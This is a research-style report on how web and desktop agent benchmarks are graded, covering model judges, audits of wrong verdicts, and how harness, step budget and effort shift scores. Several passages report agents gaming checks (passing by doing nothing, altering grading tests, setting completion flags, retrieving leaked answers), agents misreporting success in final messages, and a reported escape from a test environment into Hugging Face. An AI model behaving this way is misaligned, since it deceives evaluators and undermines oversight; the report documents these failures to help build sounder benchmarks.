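By early 2025, developers of web agents had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites and a model judge. Xue and colleagues had people grade six agents on Online-Mind2Web instead. They also built a judge of their own, WebJudge, which works in three stages:

1. It lists the key requirements in the instruction, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
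2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge deliberately ignores the agent's final message, because agents sometimes claim things that didn't happen. The second stage keeps important moments from the middle of a run without overloading the model with images. Here are the success rates according to the human graders and to WebJudge running on the model o4-mini:

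| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% |

Operator and Browser Use both had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager. On the new benchmark, Browser Use did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

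Grading explains only part of this drop, because the tasks changed as well. A program that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google Search. But the old judge, which produced Browser Use's reported score, clearly contributed. With GPT-4o, its verdicts matched human ones on 73.9% of the Online-Mind2Web runs, compared with 83.6% for WebJudge using the same model. The old judge often passed runs because it accepted the agent's final message as true.

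With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its estimates of agents' success rates were off by an average of only 3.8 percentage points. The estimates are this close because wrong passes and wrong failures largely cancel out. For Operator, the published rates imply that WebJudge wrongly failed about 29 of 300 runs and wrongly passed about 20, so it disagreed with people on about 49 runs but its overall rate was only 3 points too low. WebJudge is therefore better at estimating an agent's success rate than at judging whether a particular run succeeded.

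A stricter judge doesn't necessarily estimate success rates more accurately. On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge had a precision of 82.0% with o4-mini and 73.7% with GPT-4o. But the o4-mini version rejected so many successful runs that its success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the GPT-4o version.

### Rubrics against a single verdict

WebJudge gives one verdict for the whole run, while MyPCBench's judge gives one for each rubric item. Odysseys, which introduced the grading method that MyPCBench uses, compared the two approaches on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. People labelled every rubric item in those runs, and Jang, Koh and colleagues measured how well each approach matched them:

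| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 75.2% | 84.2% | 69.6% | 0.51 |
| Every rubric item must pass | 92.6% | 90.1% | 97.0% | 0.85 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rubric did much better, mainly because it wrongly failed far fewer good runs. A likely reason is that these tasks are long, with instructions averaging 272 words, and a single verdict requires the judge to assess everything at once.

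The comparison favours the rubric judge, though, because the human labellers answered the same questions it did, while the overall judge, from Online-Mind2Web, had to infer the requirements. If a rubric left out something the user cared about, the labellers and the rubric judge would both miss it and still agree.

The grading method also changed the ranking of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 25.0% to 21.5% when the judge gave an overall verdict, but GPT-5.4 led by 33.5% to 31.0% when every rubric item had to pass. The overall judge gave these two models lower scores than the rubric did, but it gave the two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.5-9B, higher scores.

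*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses more detailed rubrics. Its 130 tasks require an agent to search the web and write an answer with sources, and each task has a program that grades the answer using a tree of criteria. The trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603. The lowest nodes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a product page confirms the price in the answer. The program's Extractor uses a language model to pull names, prices and links out of the answer, and its Verifier uses one to check each claim, often against a screenshot of the cited page.

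Some nodes are critical, which means that the parent fails if they fail. The score of a parent node is

- 0, if any critical node below it scores less than 1
- otherwise, the average of its non-critical nodes
- 1, if it has only critical nodes and they all pass.

For example, one task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. If the budget is a critical requirement and four of the five pieces are right, an answer within the budget scores 0.8 and an answer over it scores 0. A plain average would give the over-budget answer most of the credit, even though the user can't afford the furniture.

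A person checked 720 of the bottom-level verdicts, from two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35. A developer of the grading programs then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to the person's mistakes. One came from sources that contradicted each other, which left seven grader errors, or 99% accuracy. In four of the seven, the relevant text was in a collapsed section of a web page, hidden from the grader.

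This is impressive, although ideally someone with no stake in the programs would have settled the disagreements. The 99% figure applies to individual verdicts, however, and the seven errors occurred across only 30 answers, so up to seven answers contained a wrong verdict. Many of these errors wouldn't change whether a task counts as complete, because an answer that fails three criteria still fails if the judge wrongly accepts one. The method is also labor-intensive, since building the tasks and their grading programs took more than 1,000 hours.

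### Tying checklist items to executable checks

Having a language model write the checklist is cheaper, but the model may leave out requirements or invent new ones. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (August 2026) proposed a method for tasks that already have a program to check the final result. They tested it on command-line and coding tasks rather than on websites or desktops.

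A language model writes the checklist from the instruction and the checking program before anyone looks at a run. Each item must include an exact quotation from the instruction and an explanation of how code could verify the item. Another program confirms that the quotation appears in the instruction and that any test the item refers to exists. For the main set of 87 tasks, existing tests covered 82.3% of the 713 items, new code could check another 14.9%, and only the remaining 2.8% needed a judge.

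The method doesn't run a separate test for each item, however. A second model reads the log of the run and answers yes, no or "abstain" for every item. Only displayed results and file contents count as evidence, so the agent can't earn credit by claiming success. The score is

S = yes answers ÷ (yes answers + no answers)

The program applies the official result afterwards. If the task passed, it changes every item covered by an existing test to a yes. If the task failed, it adds one failed item. In one run, the log supported all nine items but the official check rejected the saved file, so the score fell from 9/9 to 9/10.

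Letting the judge abstain is useful because a missing screenshot or log entry doesn't mean that the agent failed. MyPCBench's judge has to choose success or failure even when the evidence is missing. But leaving abstentions out of the score can inflate it. With four yes answers, one no and five abstentions, a run gets 80% although the judge could decide only half of the checklist. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide.

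The checklist ranked a randomly chosen successful run above a failed one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 62% for a single overall rating. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on matched runs just includes zero, so the evidence for this advantage is inconclusive. The checklist also matched people's judgments more often on which of two runs had made more progress (73.0% against 61.3%).

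The method worked less well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the successful and failed runs got the same score. The logs often didn't show whether the repair worked, and a better checklist can't supply that missing evidence.

### How OSWorld 2.0 limits its judges

*OSWorld 2.0* grades with code wherever it can and uses model judges only for the rest. Judges account for 11.53% of the total score across the benchmark and no more than half of the score on any single task. They answer fixed yes-or-no questions rather than giving open-ended ratings.

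The developers test each judge prompt on final states that are correct and on others that are wrong but easy to mistake for correct. For an email task, a wrong state might be a polite, fluent reply that ignores one of the sender's questions. They add a prompt to the benchmark only if several judge models classify these states accurately. Such wrong states are harder to detect than an empty document and closer to what agents produce, since most failed runs on this benchmark end in a plausible but incorrect state.

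Four judge models agreed with human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints in a test using three states from each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.6 were sometimes stricter than the human labelers. The judges were more reliable on text than on images, which is a drawback because images are one of the main reasons to use a judge.

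Limiting the judges' share of the score protects partial scores well. The least accurate judge got about 6% of its checkpoints wrong, weighted by their value. Even if all of those errors went in the same direction, the benchmark's average score would change by less than one percentage point. The limit protects full completion less, since a single wrong verdict can decide whether a task counts as complete.

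### Broader coverage and a second source of error

Without language model judges, benchmarks would have to leave out much of what people want from an agent, including research on live websites and most writing and design. A benchmark limited to what code can verify may be very accurate on a narrow set of tasks, but it would also miss correct work. The rule-based checkers recognized only 55.9% of successful attempts.

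But a judge adds its own errors to any already in the task or the rubric. A checker that looks for the wrong filename makes the same mistake every time, and someone can read the code and fix it. A judge's mistakes are harder to find because they vary from run to run and depend partly on how convincingly the agent describes its own work. Judges should therefore see the agent's reasoning and final message only when those are part of the result.

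Using a judge to train agents makes this worse, because an agent may learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. Partly for this reason, *Mind2Web 2* keeps the grading programs for 120 of its 130 tasks private.

Sun and colleagues found that the most reliable judges, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require. They trained two open models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, that are nearly as accurate at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the price. For a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, a more accurate judge is usually affordable, and a few wrong verdicts can change the ranking.

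Benchmark designers should also test a judge on runs from their own tasks and report its precision and recall, because its rate of agreement with people can mislead on its own. If an agent fails 90% of its tasks, a judge that fails every run will agree with people 90% of the time. Designers should also repeat the test as agents improve. A judge that easily detects an abandoned form may miss one wrong date in a finished one, and a sample of runs from older agents may contain few errors like the wrong date.

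## How often the verdicts are wrong

Checkers and model judges make false failures, which lower an agent's score, and false passes, which raise it. Some tasks are also broken, so every agent fails them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, a July 2026 audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong: 16 were false failures (10.7%) and 7 came from broken tasks (4.7%).

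### The audit of 150 recorded failures

All the runs were already public. Fifty-seven came from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, and the other 93 came from the AgentRewardBench collection. Those 93 covered WebArena and three other benchmarks: VisualWebArena, whose web tasks depend on images; WorkArena, which tests office work on ServiceNow's platform; and AssistantBench, whose questions agents must answer from the open web. Dong and colleagues sampled at random within each benchmark, spreading the sample across agents or applications. They used eight more runs to calibrate their labelling rules and excluded them from the results.

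They sorted the runs into four categories:

- **Genuine failure:** the agent didn't do the task, and a human grader would also reject the result.
- **False failure:** the result satisfies the task, but the checker rejected it.
- **Broken task:** the instruction is impossible, the reference answer is out of date, or the environment prevented the agent from finishing.
- **Unclear:** the published record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

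| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (9.8–29.4%) |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9%) |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (4.5–32.1%) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% (0–13.8%) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9%) |
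| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10.4–22.0%) |

Dong and colleagues calculated the interval in the bottom row with the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples. They also give intervals of 6.7–16.6% for false failures, 2.3–9.3% for broken tasks and 1.4–7.6% for unclear cases. The other intervals in the table come from applying the same formula to each benchmark's counts, and they overlap too much to rank the benchmarks by reliability. The audit found no mistakes by WorkArena's checkers, which read specific records and fields on the platform, but with 24 runs the true error rate could still be above 10%.

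The overall rate depends little on the mix of benchmarks. OSWorld supplied more than a third of the runs, but weighting all five benchmarks equally would still give a rate of 14.8%. The interval may be slightly too narrow because the formula treats every run as independent, even when two agents fail because of the same broken task.

OSWorld's result is notable because these runs used the repaired benchmark, and the audit still found eight correct solutions that the checkers had rejected.

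### Three wrong verdicts

In one WebArena task, an agent had to pick out which of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five such posts, but the benchmark recorded a failure. In all five of WebArena's false failures in the sample, string matching had rejected a correct answer. A list of titles is especially risky to grade this way, because a missing subtitle or different punctuation can make one title fail the comparison. The typed comparisons in WebArena Verified should reduce such errors.

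In one AssistantBench task, the agent had to answer a question about places to eat. It tried DuckDuckGo, which returned an error, and then Google, which showed it a CAPTCHA. The reference answer may have been correct, but the agent couldn't reach the information it needed. Whether the task was broken is partly a matter of judgment, since a more persistent agent might have gone straight to a restaurant guide. But a score of zero here is weak evidence about whether the agent could have answered the question on an ordinary internet connection.

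One OSWorld task involved the computer's battery percentage, but it was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery. The system folder where Linux lists batteries and power adapters was empty. Two of the OSWorld runs in the sample count as broken, and both appear to come from this task.

Each of these faults needs a different repair. A better comparison would fix the book list. For the AssistantBench task, an evaluator would have to detect the CAPTCHA and either rerun the task or exclude it, since rewriting the checker wouldn't remove the block. For the battery task, the developers could simulate a battery or relabel the task as impossible. Trying the task once on the released machine would have exposed the problem, and Dong and colleagues recommend replaying a sample of tasks like this before release.

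### How far the auditors agreed

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled all 150 runs, using the same written rules and the same record of the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing each other's labels or the models'. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest.

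For the remaining 46 runs, the audit used the label that the two models shared. If both models made the same mistake on one of these, nobody would have corrected it.

The models agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they reviewed (kappa 0.59). Agreement between a human group and a model was lower, at 76.0% to 81.7% (kappa 0.19 to 0.32). Kappa is much lower than the percentages because most of the runs are genuine failures, so two graders who usually chose that label would often agree by chance. The 104 runs also include every run on which the models disagreed, which makes them harder to grade than a random sample.

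On these 104 runs, Claude Sonnet found 8 wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each, and the other human group found 21. The rate therefore ranges from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who labelled the runs. The confidence interval for the 15.3% doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the final labels were correct.

When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10. The models also agreed less, with kappa falling from 0.71 to 0.60. Wrong verdicts are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only a text log of each run.

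The audit also covered the causes of the 122 genuine failures. In 36 of them (29.5%), the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". Planning problems, such as ignoring part of the instruction, accounted for 35.2% of the failures, and problems with carrying out a plan, such as clicking the wrong control, for 13.9%. These figures are less certain than the verdicts because the two models agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.41). Simple code could flag many of the repeated actions by detecting identical steps with no change on the screen, but it would have to allow for pages that are still loading.

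### What the rate means for a score

The wrong-verdict rate of 15.3% applies only to recorded failures, so it doesn't mean that scores are 15.3 points too low. Suppose an agent scores 40% on a benchmark. If 10.7% of the recorded failures were actually successes, correcting them would raise the score by about 6 points, to 46%. The broken tasks would have to be repaired to measure how the agent does on them, or else removed from the benchmark.

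The share of recorded failures that are false also depends on how good the agent is. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of correct results and never passes a wrong one, an agent that truly succeeds in 20% of 1,000 runs would have 810 recorded failures, 10 of them false (about 1%). An agent that succeeds in 80% of them would have 240 recorded failures, 40 of them false (about 17%). The stronger agent produces more correct work for the checker to reject and fewer genuine failures. The audited percentage therefore doesn't carry over to other agents, and on a benchmark that agents have nearly solved, false failures could make up most of the remaining recorded failures.

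This also explains why the AgentRewardBench results of Lù and colleagues seem to conflict with a false failure rate of 10.7%. In that study, rule-based checkers recognized only 55.9% of successful runs. If agents succeeded on 30 of 100 tasks, those checkers would fail about 80 runs, and about 13 of them would be successes. That is 16% of the recorded failures, close to the audit's result. The two studies aren't independent, though, since the audit took most of its runs from the same collection.

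The audit's main limitation is that it examined no passes, so it can't show how many recorded successes were wrong, or whether the benchmarks' scores are too low or too high overall. Partial evidence comes from AgentRewardBench, whose expert labellers judged that about 16% of the runs passed by rule-based checkers had failed. Correcting only the false failures would make agents look better than they are.

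### Credit for doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive verdict indicates success. They assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

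τ-bench, which simulates customer service, gives a clear example of wrong verdicts. An agent talks to a customer and can look up or change bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should refuse these, so the checker tests whether the database is unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

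In another 2% of the airline tasks, the checker searched the agent's reply for certain text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database would pass these too, so it would pass 40% of the airline tasks in total without solving any user's problem.

WebArena had a similar weakness. On tasks whose expected answer was "N/A", its model judge accepted an empty reply as correct. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault and WebArena's loose text matching raised agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

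Before testing any agent, designers can run every checker on the untouched initial state with an empty answer. If a checker returns a pass, an agent can pass that task by doing nothing. If designers keep such tasks, they should report the score of a do-nothing agent next to the real results.

### Shortcuts and loose checks

A checker often reads a sign that the work is done rather than the work itself. For example, some web applications keep part of their state in the browser's storage. If the checker reads that copy, an agent could change it without the application processing an order or saving a form. Similarly, a project file's metadata can describe an edit that isn't in the finished video, and an agent could use an API to set a task's status to "complete" without doing the task.

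Unlike harmless shortcuts, these don't give the user what they asked for. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script still produces a spreadsheet with the right values. But a stored flag that marks an order as sent is only evidence that the order was sent, and it is worthless if the agent set the flag itself.

An agent can also get undeserved credit without trying to deceive anyone, if the checker tests too little. In OSWorld 2.0's walking-route example, an agent that left the map set to driving might accidentally pass a check that covered only the waypoints, and its trajectory would contain nothing suspicious. The checker also has to confirm the mode of travel.

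The most serious shortcuts give the agent access to the grading material. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without completing a single job, because it could alter the tests that graded its work. Benchmarks can prevent this by keeping the checker and the reference answers on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. OSWorld partly does this, since its getters copy the result to the host computer before grading.

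Unusual patterns in a trial run can reveal a check that is too lenient. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking at tasks that agents pass far more often than expected, and at agents that succeed only on the hard tasks. They tried this on CVE-Bench, which tests hacking skills, and noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of attack. A gap in the network set-up let the agents meet the success condition without carrying out the attack, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%. Another of the benchmark's checks had treated a log entry as proof that an attack had worked, which alone had inflated results by 32.5%.

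Agents also differ greatly in how often they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its December 2026 results range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they aren't estimates of how many passes on WebArena or OSWorld are false.

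### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on sets of difficult questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agent retrieved a copy of the dataset, with the correct answers, from Hugging Face. Sometimes it noted in its reasoning that it had found the answer, then used that answer instead of its own.

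When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that is a drop of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions, it changes the overall score by only about half a point, which matters mainly when the leading agents have similar scores. Papers, blogs and copies on other sites can contain the same answers, so blocking one site doesn't solve the problem. The agents' scores on two of the three question sets also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages from before the benchmark's release.

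The problem can be much worse for older questions with many copies online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical exam questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* and distinguished three levels of leakage. The search results may point to the benchmark, a page may contain the question or the passage behind it, or a page may give both the question and the answer. The agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets. They estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4% across the six sets they tested.

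An agent that finds a leaked answer may have been able to solve the question without it. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after identifying 11 questions that a group of agents had solved in an unintended way. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 answers remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Marking every flagged answer as wrong would have lowered both scores too far.

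These studies used question-answering benchmarks, so their rates don't show how often a desktop agent finds the solution to its task. An agent could find solutions for OSWorld, because the reference answers are on Hugging Face and some of the tasks provide a browser with live web access. Agents may also do more than search. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

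Looking things up is usually part of a web task, so it can be hard to tell research from cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, usefully defines "solution contamination" as solving a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. Looking up a shop's opening hours is fine by this definition, since a user would expect the agent to do that. If the task is to correct a spreadsheet, however, copying a finished reference version from a public website is contamination, because no such version would exist online for a real user's spreadsheet.

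Dong and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with self-hosted sites allow connections only to approved addresses. For live websites, they recommend dating each task and recording every source the agent retrieves, so that others can check for leaks later. Such reviews can still miss cases, and NIST warns that its own figures on cheating count only what its transcript review detected.

### Two sets of scorers for TheAgentCompany

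Correcting a faulty checker makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The UK AI Security Institute addressed this when it began rebuilding TheAgentCompany, Xu and colleagues' simulated firm, for its own open collection of evaluations. The May 2026 version covers 34 of the 175 tasks. Each of the 34 has a scorer that follows the original as closely as possible, and some tasks whose original rules the institute considers faulty also have an improved scorer.

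It describes three kinds of fault. In a data-analysis task, the original scorer matches text and can reject a correct number over a small difference in format. In a task about grading an exam, the scorer requires results that are not in the instruction. In a task with questions about a research paper, the marking is extremely strict.

For one database exercise, the original scorer requires the agent's output files to match the reference files exactly. The improved scorer gives the output to a model judge, which can accept harmless differences. Researchers can use the original version to compare an agent with results from 2025, and the improved one to find out whether the agent did the exercise.

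The improved scorer has risks too, because model judges tend to pass attempts that should fail. By default, the judge is the same model as the agent, so a misunderstanding that led the agent to a wrong answer may also lead the judge to accept it. The evaluator can choose a different judge, which seems safer for published results.

The documentation is inconsistent about which tasks have an improved scorer. According to one part, the setting affects only the database task, but according to another, the other three tasks also have improved scorers. Reports of scores from the improved version should therefore name the scorer used for each task.

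The institute's published results don't show how much difference the new scorers make. They compare Claude Sonnet 4 on the original benchmark with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the new one, so the model, the software and sometimes the scoring rule all differ. On one database-creation task, the original result is 0.44 and the new one is 0.88, although the two agents apparently did equally well. The older agent earned 7 of 8 points, but the formula of Xu and colleagues gives only half credit for unfinished tasks, so it scored 0.5 × 7/8 ≈ 0.44. The new implementation reports the plain fraction, and 7/8 rounds to 0.88.

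Running both scorers on the same saved results would isolate the effect of the repair. A person could then examine only the cases where the verdicts differ and decide whether the new scorer corrected a false failure or introduced a false pass.

### Auditing in both directions

*OSWorld 2.0* checked for both false passes and false failures before release. Its developers looked for false passes by reviewing the tasks by hand, having coding agents write tests that tried to earn credit illegitimately, and reading the trajectories of leading agents. They looked for false failures by checking whether the scoring code or a model judge would penalize an acceptable solution, for instance over harmless formatting.

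Fixing one kind of mistake can easily cause the other. If a checker accepts only "March 5, 2026", it will fail an agent that writes "5 March 2026". If the designers loosen it to accept any text containing "March" and "5", it will also pass "March 15". A better solution is to convert the expected date and the agent's date to a standard form before comparing them.

OSWorld 2.0 chose the remedy according to how many answers could be correct. If the range of valid results was limited, it used a more tolerant comparison in code or gave a model judge a narrow question. Otherwise, it made the instruction more specific or removed the task. A more specific instruction is fairer than an unstated requirement, but it also makes the task less like an ordinary request, since real users rarely specify the date format.

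These audits missed some mistakes. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly lost points on the visa application, and GPT-5.5 got full credit for bypassing the hotel website's interface. To avoid drawing the wrong conclusions from such runs, the developers also labelled trajectories from three models by whether the agent handled each of the task's intended difficulties, failed because of it, or never faced it. A run that takes a shortcut past a difficulty counts as "untested" for that difficulty, even if the checker gave it full marks.

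## What a score depends on besides the model

The same model can get quite different scores on the same tasks, even if every verdict is correct. In the June 2026 tests in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the tasks when it took one action per turn and 18.2% when it could take several. The step budget, reasoning effort and harness can matter as much, and some of the resulting differences are larger than the gaps between competing models.

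### Step budget

A small step budget penalizes agents that work in many short turns. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, hosts the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which includes results for three budgets. Partial scores are in brackets:

| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, several actions per turn | 13.0% (46.7%) | 13.0% (49.5%) | 13.0% (49.5%) |
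| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per turn | 4.6% (20.3%) | 13.0% (39.8%) | 13.9% (49.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | 4.6% (20.0%) | 6.5% (35.8%) | 8.3% (41.5%) |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 finished almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, but with a limit of 500, Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead. Part of the reason is that each turn counts as one step, and GPT-5.5 always sends several actions per turn. GPT-5.5 averaged 95 turns per task, compared with 318 for Opus 4.7, so the limit seldom affected GPT-5.5.

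Allowing an agent more steps can cost a lot and add few completed tasks. Raising the budget from 300 to 500 steps increased the cost of testing Opus 4.7 on the whole benchmark from about $2,470 to $3,870, and the agent finished one more task. Its partial score rose by 9 points, so most of the extra work went into tasks that it still didn't finish.

### Several actions per turn

*OSWorld 2.0* tested two models with and without batching, which lets an agent click on a field, type a date and press Enter in a single turn:

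| Model | Actions per turn | Full completion | Partial score | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.4 |

Batching cut the number of turns roughly in half for both models, but its effect on success is less certain. Opus 4.7 finished four or five more tasks with batching, which could be luck, and its partial score didn't improve.

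With batching, Opus 4.7 averaged 597 tool calls per task, more than a 500-step budget allows at one call per turn. Some of the gain may therefore come from a larger effective budget.

On easier tasks, batching several actions into one turn mainly saves time. Aggarwal and colleagues, who built the cua-speedrun platform to compare agents on identical virtual machines, limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per turn on a set of OSWorld tasks. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

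### Reasoning effort

Most recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the best setting depends on the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but medium took twice as long and cost about twice as much. On OSWorld 2.0, going from low to medium effort raised its partial score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added only 0.2 points and cost 72% more than medium.

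Too little reasoning can even make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, scored 33.6% on OSWorld at low effort and took 492 seconds per task. At medium effort it scored 57.6% and took 268 seconds. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

At higher effort, a model can also earn a higher partial score without completing more tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum, while the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

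OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the highest score at any effort level. This shows what a model can do at its best setting. But choosing the setting after seeing the results favours lucky runs, and the best-scoring setting may be slower or more expensive than most users would accept.

### The harness

A better harness can make more difference than a higher step limit. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 scored 28% on OSWorld with 100 steps when it came out in February 2025. Three weeks later, the same model scored 34.5% with only 50 steps in the Agent S2 harness.

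However, no harness is best in every case. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna through OpenAI's API and through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. At low effort, Codex raised the score from 61.8% to 75.6% but roughly doubled the time. At medium effort, Codex was both less accurate and slower, scoring 67.6% in 189 seconds compared with the API's 75.6% in 119 seconds. The tests used only 50 tasks, so each score is fairly uncertain, but comparing the two at a single effort level would have been misleading.

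### Code access and Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

An agent that can run code may be able to avoid the graphical interface. To find out how often, one reviewer for Epoch AI sorted all 361 OSWorld tasks in common use, and a second checked a sample. The 361 exclude eight tasks that need Google Drive.

About 15% of the tasks require only a terminal. In one, for example, the user wants to force-quit a frozen LibreOffice window from the command line. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts, especially when it edits spreadsheets. Almost half of the tasks therefore require little or no use of the graphical interface.

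Epoch AI noticed that agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the OSWorld leaderboard than agents limited to the screen. The agents also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of code access alone. Removing the code tool doesn't fully prevent scripting. In one run without the tool, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages and used them to build a table of contacts.

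A higher OSWorld score may therefore reflect better scripting rather than better use of a screen. The same is true of OSWorld 2.0, where agents with similar partial scores worked in different ways. Code, APIs and files made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity. They made up 37% of Opus 4.7's, and the graphical interface made up another 37%.

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. In one, the agent has to calculate a price from a table. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another is about films on the "IMDB Top 30 list", which Epoch AI couldn't identify. A third is worded only as a question about what to do when an unwanted page opens every time Chrome starts, so an agent that took it literally would answer the question and fail.

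Other instructions are ambiguous without being wrong. One is to align a text box on each of three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the intended meaning was clear. Human testers completed about 72% of the original tasks, so Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects at most 28%. The real share is probably smaller, because people also fail for other reasons.

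OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time because the test keeps changing. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 repair altered most of the instructions and checkers, which is more than XLANG Lab's account of its fixes suggests. The maintainers then changed about another 10% of the instructions. A further 10% of tasks depend on live web data, which also changes. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even if agents haven't improved. Epoch AI wrote its review when the best scores were almost 70%, and later repairs may have removed some of the errors it found.

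### Five scores for Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 has at least five published scores on OSWorld 2.0:

| Source | Tasks | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
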